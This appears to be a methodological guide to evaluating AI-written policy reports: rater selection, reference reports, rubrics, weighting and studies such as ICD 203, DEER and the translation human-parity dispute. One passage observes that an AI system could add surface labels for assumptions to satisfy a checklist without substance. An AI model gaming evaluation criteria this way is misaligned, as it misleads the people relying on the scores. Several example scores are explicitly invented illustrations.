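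When an AI system is given an analyst's report to revise, the study should score both the original and the revision. If the system returned the battery report almost unchanged, it would match the reference report but deserve no credit. A revision that scored higher than the original would show that AI is useful for editing analysts' work, which is a different claim from the one in the running example.

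### What the rater can see

A rater with only the report can judge whether it is clear and whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it presents. A rater who doesn't know the subject won't notice an invented figure or a missing argument. King and Worthington's three editors, who had not read the manuscripts, were in much the same position. A rater who also has the sources can check the report's claims and, given enough time, find evidence it should have used. The reference report gives the rater one professional's view of what to include, so the rater doesn't have to work that out from the sources.

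*SEAHORSE* (2023), a collection of ratings for about 96,000 summaries in six languages, combined the first two arrangements. Raters first saw only the summary and said whether it was comprehensible, repetitive and grammatical. They then saw the article and judged whether the summary was faithful to it, covered its main ideas and was concise. They never compared a summary with the human-written reference, because the researchers wanted to reward relevant summaries that differed from it. The ratings partly support this choice. Raters found 54% of the human-written references fully supported by the article, compared with 69% of the summaries from a version of Google's PaLM trained for the task. A rater using those references as the standard would sometimes have marked a summary down for leaving out an unsupported statement.

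In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) compared four ways of having online workers judge AI summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. One way used atomic content units, which are single facts taken from the reference summary. The researchers listed the facts, and workers only had to say whether each one appeared in the AI summary.

| Protocol | Visible besides the AI summary | Instruction to raters | GPT-3 | BRIO |
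|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Nothing | Imagine this summarizes a longer news article: how good is it? | 3.72 | 3.51 |
| Reference-free | The article | How well does it capture all and only the key points? | 3.76 | 3.49 |
| Reference-based | The reference summary | How similar is the information in the two summaries? | 2.74 | 3.07 |
| Atomic content units | The reference summary and its list of facts | Is this fact present? | 0.27 | 0.43 |

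The first three protocols used a scale from 1 to 5 and 100 sampled articles, with three ratings per summary. The last row gives the share of the reference's facts that appeared in the AI summary. GPT-3, a large general-purpose model, scored higher than BRIO, a smaller system trained specifically for summarization, when raters could not see the reference, and lower when they could. The reference summaries scored 2.85 under the prior protocol and 2.94 under the reference-free one, lower than all four AI models in that comparison.

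The researchers also compared the average scores of 12 specialized summarization systems, including BRIO, across protocols. A correlation of 1 means that two protocols order and space the systems identically, 0 means that there is no linear relationship, and −1 means that one protocol reverses the other. The prior and reference-free scores correlated at 0.93, so workers who had the article gave the systems almost the same relative scores as workers who had never seen it. Both sets of scores also rose with summary length, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.88. Reference-free and reference-based scores correlated at −0.25, although both are meant to measure whether a summary contains the important information. With only 12 systems, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.4, so the result shows only that the two protocols did not clearly agree.

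Liu and colleagues suspect that raters often score what they like in general and then give much the same score when asked about a specific task. Among four workers they examined more closely, a worker's reference-free scores correlated at 0.40 with that worker's own prior scores, but at only 0.19 with other workers' reference-free scores. Personal taste predicted a rating better than other people's answers to the same question did. The evidence from this comparison is thin because the four workers had rated only about 20 examples.

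Something other than bias may explain the 0.93. A system that writes clearly may also select information well, in which case the prior scores would partly measure real quality. A longer summary also has room for more of the key points. The study cannot separate these explanations from bias.

It also does not show that raters judge quality better with a reference. The reference-based workers had to rate similarity and did not have the article, so the instruction, the source and the reference all changed at once. The references were also weak. They were the bullet-point references that freelancers later outperformed in the research on news summaries. They averaged 55 words, shorter than the output of every system tested, so adding information to a longer summary could only make it less similar. A clean test would ask two groups of raters the same question about the same report, give both groups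 the sources, and show the reference to only one group.

The summaries in this experiment averaged fewer than 80 words. A worker can compare one with a news article in a few minutes, but checking a 7,000-word report against its sources takes hours. Raters of long reports may therefore rely even more on general impressions. Current models also write far better than GPT-3 did, so fluent writing is now a weaker sign that the content is correct.

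### Omissions and anchoring

Suppose the analyst's report on battery subsidies discusses the risk that trading partners will retaliate with tariffs, and the AI report doesn't mention it. A trade economist would notice the omission without a reference report. A rater with a general background would probably notice it only when comparing the two reports, because nothing in a well-written report draws attention to what is missing.

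Liu and colleagues' data support this argument up to a point. When workers checked for individual facts, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.75. On the three protocols with a 1-to-5 scale, it was between 0.22 and 0.35. People without special knowledge can evidently check a report against a list fairly consistently. But they may be consistent about facts that don't matter, since the protocol weighted every fact equally. The rubric should therefore list the facts in an expert's report and weight them.

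The main argument against showing the reference is that raters may treat it as the right answer. Research on synthetic speech describes a similar problem in a common listening test, where people rate several artificial voices against a labeled human recording. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024) found signs that listeners gave higher scores to voices that resembled the recording, which it calls reference-matching bias. The test also includes a deliberately degraded sample, and listeners gave the other voices lower scores when that sample kept the recording's natural rhythm. Reference-matching bias can penalize natural voices that don't resemble the recorded speaker, and it could similarly penalize sound reports that take a different approach from the reference.

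A score based on one reference also depends on who produced that reference. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) scored the same output from one system on a multilingual benchmark against two sets of reference answers, and got 91.62 with one set and 86.67 with the other. The gap was 7.55 points in Hindi but only 0.78 in Swedish, where both sets happened to favor the same system. Agreement between two references therefore doesn't guarantee that either is neutral.

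The danger is greater for analytic reports, because they leave more room for valid disagreement. The Behavioural Insights Team's two evidence reviews shared few references, so a rater who scored the AI-assisted review with the other one open would have seen many apparent omissions and might have given no credit for sources that appeared only in the AI-assisted review. Raters can also mistake improvements for errors. If an AI report reached a different conclusion from the analyst's because it used newer battery prices, a rater who assumed that the analyst had checked the prices might think the AI report was wrong.

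Hiding the reference also has a drawback, as the close match between prior and reference-free scores suggests. Without it, raters may reward polish and length, which AI systems produce easily. Whether this is worse than anchoring on the reference depends on the raters and the criterion. Subject experts already know what a report should cover, so a reference helps them little and may anchor their judgments. For non-experts judging coverage, a reference probably helps enough to justify that risk, provided that they can also record what the AI report has and the reference lacks. A single analyst's view is a poor standard for judging the quality of the conclusions, whoever the raters are.

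One compromise is to have raters score a report first, then read the reference and revise the score, giving a reason for any change. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) used a similar sequence, in which physicians answered a question unaided, saw an AI model's answer with its sources, and then decided whether to keep or change their own. If a rater lowers a score because the report omits retaliation, an expert can later decide whether that omission mattered. But raters may keep their first score to stay consistent, which would make the reference look less influential than it is.

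Another compromise is to give raters both the AI report and the analyst's reference report without saying which is which. Raters can then use each report to find gaps in the other, and they have no reason to treat either as a model answer unless they guess who wrote it.

### The two conditions together in the running example

For the main study of 40 questions, a research librarian assembles a packet of 60 source documents for each question before anybody writes. The analyst and the AI system both receive the packet, and both may also search the web up to the cut-off date. Barring web searches would separate synthesis from search more cleanly, but officials need report writers who can do both. The study saves a copy of every outside source a report cites. The AI system has no access to the analysts' files or example reports. Raters receive the source packet, the saved copies and both reports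 in a pair, with nothing to show which is the reference.

A side experiment then measures how much these choices matter. It uses the eight questions that already have two human reports, and 12 new raters who have not taken part in the main study. For each question, the AI system writes a second report after reading three of the analysts' earlier reports on other subjects. All raters score AI reports on the same scale from 1 to 5, with the same instruction and the source packet to hand. In half the cases they also see the reference report, labeled as an analyst's report on the same question. This produces a factorial design, in which every version of one condition occurs with every version of the other. Here are some invented average scores:

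| AI report written | Reference hidden from rater | Reference visible to rater |
|---|---|---|
| Without example reports | 3.6 (A) | 3.0 (B) |
| With example reports | 3.7 (C) | 3.6 (D) |

The examples add 0.1 points when raters can't see the reference and 0.6 when they can. The difference between those two effects, 0.5 points, is the interaction. The average effect, 0.35 points, doesn't match the effect in either condition. If the examples had added 0.3 points in both conditions, there would be no interaction, and the study could report a single effect of examples.

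The invented scores could mean that examples made the AI reports look more like the analysts' work, and that raters rewarded the likeness only when they had a reference to compare the reports with. If so, seeing the reference misled the raters. The scores could also mean that the examples taught the system to cover an important topic, such as retaliation, and that the reference helped raters by reminding them of the topic, whose absence they otherwise didn't notice.

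The second analyst's reports can help to show whether raters marked the AI reports down for real gaps or for differing from the reference. Six further raters score the second analyst's reports on the same eight questions. For each question, three raters see the reference and three do not. If the scores fall from 4.0 without the reference to 3.5 with it, a competent analyst has lost almost as much as the AI system did without examples, which suggests that raters were marking reports down for differing from the reference. If the scores stay at 4.0, real gaps in the AI reports are the more likely explanation.

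Raters should rotate so that nobody scores the same question twice, because a rater who has read the reference report on battery subsidies will remember it when scoring the next report on batteries. A random draw divides the 12 raters into four groups of three and numbers the eight questions. The letters in the table of scores show which combination each group receives.

| Questions | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
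|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 and 6 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 and 7 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 and 8 | D | A | B | C |

Each rater sees every question once and every combination twice. Each combination gets three ratings per question, for a total of 96 ratings across the four combinations. A harsh rater or a hard question therefore affects all four averages equally. Sharma and colleagues used a similar rotation for their surgeons. Each rater reads eight AI reports and four reference reports in random order, about 84,000 words in total.

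A rater who has read the analyst's report on port security may still hold the next AI report to a higher standard, even when that report's reference is hidden. This would make the difference between the two columns look smaller than it is. Using separate raters for each column would prevent this, but then a difference between the columns might only mean that one group was stricter.

With eight questions, the side experiment can detect a large interaction but can't rule out a moderate one. The uncertainty around an interaction, measured as a difference between two differences, is twice that around the average effect of the examples. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested whether the gap between physicians and a standalone AI system changed when the physicians had AI assistance. The estimated odds ratio was 2.21 (95% confidence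 interval 0.68 to 7.35), where 1 would mean no change. The paper correctly reports no evidence of an interaction, but its data are also compatible with a very large one. If the side experiment produces a similarly wide interval, the report should give the four averages separately and leave open whether the effect of examples depends on what the rater sees.

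## What makes a report good, and how is that turned into criteria?

If raters gave a report on battery subsidies only an overall score, one might reward its figures and another its prose, and the scores would not show what each had rewarded. A rubric reduces this problem because raters score each criterion separately.

### Making a criterion that raters can apply

Designers usually begin with a list of what professionals already expect of a good report. One item might be that the report considers alternatives, which is too vague to score because some raters would accept a single sentence about cheaper imports and others wouldn't. A usable definition could be that the report compares its recommendation with the realistic alternatives and answers the best arguments for them.

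The designers then describe what each score means. A battery report would get 1 if it considered only subsidies, and 3 if it described tax credits or imports without comparing their costs and effects. It would get 5 if it compared all the options on the same terms and explained when another option would be preferable. Scores of 2 and 4 are for reports that fall in between.

Next, a few people pilot the criteria by scoring reports from outside the study and discussing their disagreements. If one person gives a report a 2 and another gives it a 5 because they read "realistic" differently, the designers rewrite the definition. If rewriting doesn't help, they drop the criterion.

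Researchers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs assessed clinical notes using seven of the nine criteria in the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). According to *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, they left out "useful" because its description, "extremely relevant", was too ambiguous to apply, and "up-to-date" because they had not collected the patients' other recent notes. Both qualities matter to a doctor, but raters would largely have been guessing at the scores.

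### Four sets of criteria

The best-known criteria for intelligence reports were a response to the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. A 2004 law called for standards of analysis, as Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman recount in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), whose 2015 version has nine "analytic tradecraft standards". ODNI also has a 26-page rating scale for evaluators, which van Gelder, who studies reasoning and argument, describes in a blog post. Two raters agree on a rating for each standard and explain it in writing, and a third checks their work.

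*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 50 report-writing tasks for AI systems. Its criteria are based on 80 professional standards from 20 fields, including medicine, law and finance. A panel merged the overlapping requirements into seven dimensions with 25 subdimensions, and ten outside experts voted to pass or fail each one. The panel wrote 101 items for the five dimensions that concern the quality of the report, and software assesses the other two by checking claims against sources. The outside experts came from computer science, AI, biology, chemistry, mathematics and psychology, so policy analysts have not tested whether the criteria suit their work.

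*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) took its criteria from 132 articles by experts, most of them reviews of research. For each article, an AI model wrote a research task and a list of yes-or-no items that a good report should satisfy. If the article itself satisfied fewer than 90% of the items on information or on analysis, the model had to start again. Annotators edited the lists, and subject experts spent more than 400 hours refining them.

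| Set | What it covers | Scoring | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 and its rating scale | Sources and methods; uncertainty; separating information from assumptions and judgments; alternatives; relevance and implications; logic; consistency with earlier judgments; accuracy; visuals | Poor, Fair, Good or Excellent, except for accuracy | After practice, novices' scores correlated with experts' ratings |
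| PDQI-9 | Whether a clinical note is up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and internally consistent | 1 to 5 against a description of an ideal note | Earlier research found it valid and reliable, but it worked poorly for emergency notes |
| DEER | Fulfilling the request; analysis; structure; format and style; ethics; sufficiency of information; integrity of information | 1 to 10 for each of 101 items, plus automatic source checks | Ten experts approved the criteria, and AI judges' scores correlated with experts' ratings |
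| DeepResearch Bench II | Information, analysis and presentation, in 9,430 items specific to the 132 tasks | Yes or no | Experts refined the items, and the best AI judge matched human verdicts on 91.75% of them in ten reports |

The rating scale makes an exception for accuracy because nobody can know whether a forecast is accurate when it is new. Its levels for that standard are "Unclear", "Conditioned" and "Unconditioned", which describe how the writer states a judgment rather than whether it is right. Raters therefore may not be able to measure everything a criterion's name implies.

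Criteria also may not transfer from one kind of document to another. *Beyond Time Saved* recommends PDQI-9 as a starting point for outpatient notes but cites a study in which it did not adequately distinguish good emergency notes from bad ones. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* tested AI note-taking and added two items to PDQI-9, "free from hallucination" (invented content) and "free from bias".

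### What the two benchmarks found

In both benchmarks, AI judges scored AI systems' reports much higher on presentation than on analysis. The top system in DeepResearch Bench II, OpenAI's o3-based Deep Research agent, passed 45.4% of the items overall. It passed 89.2% of the presentation items, but only 49.9% of the analysis items and 40.0% of the information items. The other seven systems showed a similar pattern, and none passed more than 52% of the analysis items.

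In *DEER*, five deep research agents averaged between 7.0 and 7.5 out of 10 for format and style, but only 4.2 to 4.8 for fulfilling the request. A score of 5 or 6 means a standard professional report, and a 3 or 4 means an entry-level one with several important omissions. The agents often failed to make clear what their reports covered, what they left out and why. In an example breakdown from the *DEER* slides, this aspect scored 3.8 and reasoning scored 5.0.

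Web search did not improve the analysis. With search, Claude Opus 4.5's score for analytical soundness fell from 5.70 to 5.14, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 6.21 to 6.05. Search did raise Claude's score for the integrity of its information from 2.27 to 6.92. Han and colleagues suggest that a lot of outside material can make a report's argument less clear.

These systems date from 2025, so current ones may do considerably better. The results also do not show how far the systems trailed human professionals, because DEER compared only AI systems. Li and colleagues do conclude that there is a substantial gap between AI and experts, but they had rejected any list of items on which the expert article did not do well, so each article did well on its own list. As with DeepSynth-Eval, a second expert writing on the same question might also have missed many of the items.

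### General and question-specific criteria

General criteria, such as those in ICD 203 and PDQI-9, are the same for every report, so researchers can compare scores across questions and see where a writer is consistently weak. Because these criteria do not name any particular content, they suit many kinds of document, but the rater has to know what the content should be. Li and colleagues make this point about an item in the medical benchmark HealthBench, on which raters judge whether an answer describes common causes of muscle weakness in infants. A rater with no medical knowledge could pass an answer that named the wrong causes.

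Question-specific criteria can specify the content a report must include. One criterion from Li and colleagues requires a report to attribute labor loss in small cities to a mismatch in the structure of jobs, and anyone can check whether it does. They would not accept a criterion that required only that the report "gave reasons for labor loss."

Han and colleagues tested how much each kind of criterion helps. Two experts gave an overall score to each of 45 reports, three on each of 15 questions. Five AI models then judged the same reports using increasingly detailed instructions.

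| What the AI judges received | Correlation with experts' scores | Agreement with experts on which of two reports was better |
|---|---|---|
| A request for one overall score | 0.63 | 68% |
| Broad dimensions | 0.66 | 77% |
| Detailed general items as well | 0.64 | 76% |
| Expert guidance on the question as well | 0.73 | 84% |

The question-specific guidance listed what an adequate report must contain. For a report on a mathematical planning method, it had 12 points, including an example where the method's usual guarantee fails. Adding the detailed general items improved agreement only when the judges also had this guidance, so the two seem to work best together. However, each correlation comes from only three reports per question, so a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 means very little. Human raters who know the subject may need less guidance than the AI judges did.

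Question-specific rubrics take time to write. For *DRACO*, a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 26 experts to write rubrics for 100 tasks. The rubrics averaged 39 criteria each. An expert usually took 45 to 60 minutes to write a first draft with an AI model's help, and other experts then reviewed it. At that rate, first drafts for 40 policy questions would take 30 to 40 hours.

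### Can a rubric taken from the reference report reward a new idea?

Turning the analyst's reference report into a checklist saves this time, but the checklist gives no credit for good points the analyst missed. Suppose the analyst discusses retaliation by trading partners, and the AI report finds that the subsidies would also draw engineers away from electric grid projects. The checklist has an item on retaliation but none on engineers, so the AI report gets no credit for that finding, even though it may be the most valuable point in either report.

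This problem is common because competent writers often make different points. For example, a checklist based on either of the Behavioural Insights Team's two evidence reviews would have omitted two of the other's six mechanisms. Such a checklist can show that an AI report lacks something in the reference, but it can rarely show that the AI report is better.

Li and colleagues reduced the problem by having their experts remove inessential items and add important ones that were missing. Han and colleagues' experts started from the question and listed what any adequate report should cover. Starting from the question avoids copying one writer's choices, but the experts can still overlook a good idea.

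A checklist is useful for finding omissions, but raters also need a way to credit points that aren't on it. Because this could lead them to reward a long report for novelty alone, they should have to name each additional point, identify the evidence for it and explain how it could affect the decision the report informs.

### Van Gelder's objections to the intelligence scale

Van Gelder accepts that the ODNI's scale covers the right subjects, but he doubts that it measures them well. Apart from the inconsistency of individual raters, he worries most that they will treat the standards as a checklist. For example, one standard calls for a report to distinguish information from assumptions and judgments. A tired rater might see a few sentences labeled as assumptions and give a high score without checking whether those assumptions are the important ones. Raters in a study by his research group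 raised the same concern. It applies especially to AI reports, because an AI system can easily add such labels if its instructions mention them.

He also objects to how the standards are divided. A single rating covers sources, data and methods, although a report can describe its sources carefully without describing its methods. Other standards overlap. Weighing alternatives is part of arguing logically, so a report that ignores alternatives may lose marks under both standards. Splitting some standards and merging others would help, but having more standards would make the scale slower to use.

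Rating a report is already demanding. To judge whether it has dealt with the plausible alternatives, a rater has to work out what they are, which can be as hard as writing the report. Van Gelder suggests that it may be quicker to start from full marks and deduct points for problems. He thinks the 26 pages give novices too little help and hinder experts, who can often see at once what is wrong.

The best reply comes from an experiment by Marcoci and colleagues, who belonged to the same research project as van Gelder. Postgraduates with no intelligence training practiced on one report in small groups for 45 minutes, then used a slightly simplified version of the scale to score 13 others. Their total scores correlated at 0.61 with ratings by experienced evaluators who knew the problems well and used a different method. Raters responding only to irrelevant features would probably not have agreed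 this closely with those evaluators.

The reply is limited because the reports answered self-contained puzzles and the experienced evaluators were project members. Raters who merely ticked boxes could also have produced a positive correlation if better reports happened to contain more labels. Still, the result suggests that imperfect criteria can capture much of what experts value. Van Gelder's alternative also has a weakness, because a rater who looks only for faults may not notice that a well-written report has left out retaliation.

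### Totals, weights and fatal errors

Van Gelder's strongest objection is to adding up the ratings, which the scale's instructions neither require nor rule out. In a simple total, a lack of charts lowers the score as much as bad logic does, and a report with terrible logic can make up the lost points on other criteria. Multiplying the ratings would prevent this, but a report with no charts might then score zero.

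Marcoci and colleagues tried both a simple total and a set of minimum ratings for each overall grade. Such minimums are hard to get right. A report rated Excellent on seven criteria and Poor on logic would get 21 points out of 24, but the minimums would put it in the lowest of five grades. That grade seems fair for poor logic, but a report rated Poor only on visual information would get the same total and the same grade. Scores based on the minimums also agreed less well with the experienced evaluators' ratings than the totals did (0.51 compared with 0.61), although 13 reports are too few to show which method is better.

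Such severe treatment is better reserved for errors that could do serious harm. Zhong and colleagues subtract up to 500 points for dangerous medical advice. Even if every positive criterion in one of their average rubrics carried the maximum weight, a perfect report would score only about 590 points, so a 500-point deduction would remove more than five-sixths of its score.

Any total score gives weights to its dimensions, even if nobody chose them. DeepResearch Bench II gives each item one point, and an average task has 52.9 items on information, 12.8 on analysis and 5.7 on presentation, so information makes up about three-quarters of the total. OpenAI's agent came first on this total with 45.4%, ahead of the agent built on Gemini 3 Pro with 44.6%. If the three dimensions counted equally, the Gemini agent would lead by 59.96% to 59.66%. DEER averages its dimensions equally, so ethics and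 compliance count as much as analytical soundness.

The same thing could happen with the two reports on battery subsidies. Here are some invented scores from 1 to 5:

| Criterion | Analyst's report | AI report |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | 4 |
| Coverage | 3 | 5 |
| Reasoning | 5 | 3 |
| Clarity | 3 | 4 |
| **Average with equal weights** | **3.75** | **4.00** |
| **Average with reasoning counted twice** | **4.00** | **3.80** |

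Equal weights are defensible if nobody can agree which criterion matters most. Counting reasoning twice is also defensible, because the official's decision depends on a sound argument. Researchers who choose between these weightings after seeing the scores could decide which reports win. They should set the weights beforehand, publish the scores for each criterion, and say so if another reasonable set of weights would change the verdict.

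Weights matter less when one report is better at nearly everything. In DRACO, weighted and unweighted scores gave a broadly similar picture of the systems. But AI and human reports often have different strengths. In the Dutch discharge summaries, for example, the AI versions were less complete but more concise.

### Overall judgments and the halo effect

Asking raters for a single overall judgment avoids having to set weights for separate criteria. An expert can consider how a report's qualities combine, for example when one wrong price ruins an otherwise careful argument. But each rater then applies their own weights, which nobody else can inspect. In *Using voice to create inpatient progress notes*, researchers collected both the nine PDQI-9 scores and an overall rating. If the scores and the overall rating favor different reports, the rubric may have the wrong weights or lack a criterion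 that raters care about.

Scores on separate criteria may also not be independent, because of the halo effect, in which one impression influences every score. A rater who enjoys a report's opening, for example, may then give it higher marks for accuracy and reasoning. Six scores would then contain little more information than one. Personal taste, which seemed to drive ratings of Liu and colleagues' news summaries, could affect rubric scores in the same way.

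In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, neurology notes had the highest average score on all ten items, and cardiology notes had the lowest on eight. A halo effect could produce this pattern, but the neurology notes may also have been better in every respect.

A small experiment can distinguish these explanations. Researchers make a second version of a report with the same facts and arguments but clumsier sentences, and give each version to different raters. The clumsier version should get lower clarity scores. If its accuracy scores are lower too, the writing has influenced the raters' judgment of the facts. Asking raters to cite a passage or an omission to support each score may reduce this influence, because they have to look for evidence on each criterion.

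### The criteria in the running example

The study of 40 policy questions uses six general criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, with written descriptions of scores 1, 3 and 5. For each question, raters also get a short list of points that a report should cover. Two outside experts write this list from the brief before seeing either report. Raters can give credit for other important points under the conditions described above.

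Clarity counts half as much as each of the other criteria. The three criteria for analytic quality (reasoning, alternatives and uncertainty) therefore make up six-elevenths of the total score. The study also publishes the result with equal weights, and raters give each report a separate overall score as a check on the total.

An error is fatal if it is an invented source or a factual mistake whose correction would reverse the main recommendation. If at least two of the three raters identify the same fatal error, the report's total becomes 1, whatever its other scores. This rule also applies to the analysts' reports.

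The designers try out the criteria on reports from outside the study and rewrite any that raters interpret differently. They begin with these definitions:

| Criterion | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The facts and figures are correct, and the cited sources support them. |
| Coverage | The report includes the evidence and considerations that matter most to the decision. |
| Reasoning | The conclusions follow from the evidence and from assumptions that the report states. |
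| Alternatives | The report compares its recommendation with realistic alternatives and answers the best arguments for them. |
| Uncertainty | The report expresses as much confidence in each main judgment as the evidence justifies, and explains what could change it. |
| Clarity | An official who is not a specialist can quickly find and understand the main points. |

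## Who should the raters be, and how should they be prepared?

Raters need different kinds of knowledge to judge the six criteria. An economist who studies the battery industry can see that a cost figure is out of date. A logician might miss that but notice that the recommendation doesn't follow from the evidence. The official deciding on the subsidy knows best whether the report helps with that decision.

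| Rater | Can judge | Will often miss |
|---|---|---|
| Subject expert | Accuracy and omissions | Passages that outsiders can't follow |
| Expert in reasoning | Whether the argument holds together | False premises and missing facts |
| Intended reader | Usefulness and clarity | Technical errors |
| Crowd worker (someone who does small online tasks for a fee) | Readability, at most | Most problems of content |

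One panel rarely covers all of this, and subject experts also differ in how specialized they are. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, hired five experts to judge AI-written reports, mostly on computer science. In one round, the experts took existing questions within or near their field. In another, they wrote questions about topics they knew intimately. When an AI judge disagreed with the experts about which passages were irrelevant, the researchers showed them its reasons. The experts deferred to the AI judge more often in the first round, while in the second they tended to call both views acceptable. The two rounds used different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

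Specialists aren't always the better choice, because they may expect details that no official needs. Hwang and colleagues suggest using less specialized experts when the aim is to learn what general users would think. Readers can also disagree. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to find AI-improved scientific texts clearer than the human originals. But on trustworthiness, some preferred the originals and others strongly preferred the AI versions, and an average would have hidden this disagreement.

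### The dispute over human parity in translation

Research on machine translation shows how much the choice of raters can matter. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al., 2018) reported that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators. "Human parity" meant that their scores did not differ significantly, which is weaker than showing non-inferiority.

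Microsoft evaluated its Chinese-to-English translation systems with bilingual crowd workers, 15 in each round. They saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's top-ranked system averaged 69.0 and the professional translations 68.5. The researchers planted bad translations to catch careless workers and ran the evaluation three times on the same sentences. However, almost the same people took part each time, so the repeats show that these workers were consistent but don't show whether other raters would have agreed with them.

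Two groups soon re-examined the same translations. For *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) recruited two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology. The raters went through 49 news documents in order, with the neighboring Chinese sentences visible, and ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations, producing 6,675 pairwise judgments. On texts originally written in Chinese, the professionals' rankings gave the human translation a score of 2.25 and Microsoft's 1.20. The researchers' rankings gave scores of 1.32 and 0.94, a difference that was not statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more than the researchers did, with a kappa of 0.25 compared with 0.13, although both figures are low.

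The choice of texts also affected the result. Half of Microsoft's test sentences were originally in English, and a translator had put them into Chinese for the test. For these sentences, Toral and colleagues found no significant difference between the human and Microsoft translations, probably because translated text tends to be simpler and so easier for a machine to translate.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, used only professional translators and varied how much of the text they saw. Four of them judged which translation better expressed the meaning of the Chinese, sometimes for single sentences and sometimes for whole articles. The two groups later combined their work, and Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, give the full results:

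| What the translators saw | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

The preference was statistically significant only when raters saw whole articles. In one article, the machine output had three different names for the same app ("Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move"), which a rater who sees only one sentence can't notice.

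Neither expertise nor some context was therefore enough on its own. Professionals who saw only single sentences found no clear difference, and the researchers who served as raters for Toral and colleagues had some context but found no significant gap. A report on battery subsidies poses the same problem on a larger scale. If its cost estimate changes between the second chapter and the sixth, only someone who reads both chapters and knows which figure is plausible can say what went wrong.

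This evidence may be circular, because Läubli, Sennrich and Volk assumed that the human translations were better and looked for a method that would reveal it. Professionals might simply prefer the way other professionals write. The 2020 paper includes a partly independent check. One of its bilingual authors, who didn't know where each translation came from, found at least one error in 118 of 150 machine-translated sentences and in 81 of the professional translations. This supports the professionals' verdict, but it relies on one person.

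A larger study also found that crowd workers underrated human translations. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), 70 crowd workers and six professional translators rated translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the professionals' scores placed the two human translations first and second out of ten, while the crowd workers' scores placed them second and seventh.

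Microsoft's claim was premature, but human translations have since lost their lead. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that the human translation ranked first for five of six language pairs in the main annual evaluations of 2022 and 2023, but for none of three in 2024. Researchers can therefore no longer assume that good raters will prefer the human text. They need to test raters in some other way, for example by planting errors.

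### Crowd workers and teachers

Translation raters at least have a source text to check against. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, studied short stories, which have no correct version. They took 200 writing prompts, each with a story by a Reddit user and one by GPT-2, an early language model. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowd-work site, and three English teachers rated the stories from 1 to 5. These are the averages for relevance to the prompt:

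| Raters | Human stories | GPT-2 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, one kind of story | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd workers, both kinds side by side | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one kind at a time | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The range in the first row comes from repeating the task on three days with different workers. GPT-2's stories often went off topic. The teachers noticed this without a human story for comparison, but crowd workers noticed it clearly only when they had one.

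Many workers hardly read the stories. On average, 42% of the ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on each one. This was not visible in Mechanical Turk's records, because workers open several tasks at once and the site times them all simultaneously. It recorded an average of 360 seconds per story for one worker whose real average was 22. Stricter entry requirements, such as a record of 10,000 approved tasks, made little difference to how much work was rushed. The teachers were not much more expensive, at $187.50 for 200 stories compared with $144 for the crowd workers.

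The teachers had rated all the human stories a week before the GPT-2 ones, so the order could have influenced their ratings. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) mixed the two kinds of story at random and gave them to three other teachers, who again preferred the human stories.

GPT-2 made mistakes that current models seldom make, so experts may now find the task harder. Hwang and colleagues' experts compared reports from six recent systems and agreed on only 55.0% of pairs, but this measure counted a disagreement whenever one expert declared a tie and the other didn't. Giving half credit in those cases raised agreement to 82.9%. Agreement was also higher when the systems differed more in quality. In *GDPval* (2025), which compared AI and human work on professional tasks, experts from the relevant occupation agreed 71% of the time, although they spent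 over an hour on each comparison.

Crowd workers make mistakes that experts don't. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) looked at conversations containing a reply that experts considered dismissive. In 48% of them, at least one crowd worker thought the reply showed understanding or validated the other person's feelings. No two experts disagreed in that way. A smooth but evasive passage in a policy report could mislead inexperienced raters in a similar way.

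### How to recruit raters

Recruitment should start by testing candidates on the rating task, because credentials only show that someone has done similar work before. *The Next Chapter* (2023), a study of AI storytelling, screened workers by having them rate seven stories, including human ones and near-nonsense from a very simple program. Workers qualified if they gave the human writing at least 3.5 and the nonsense no more than 2. For policy reports, a better test is a short report with planted faults, such as a wrong figure, a source that doesn't support its sentence and a conclusion that doesn't follow.

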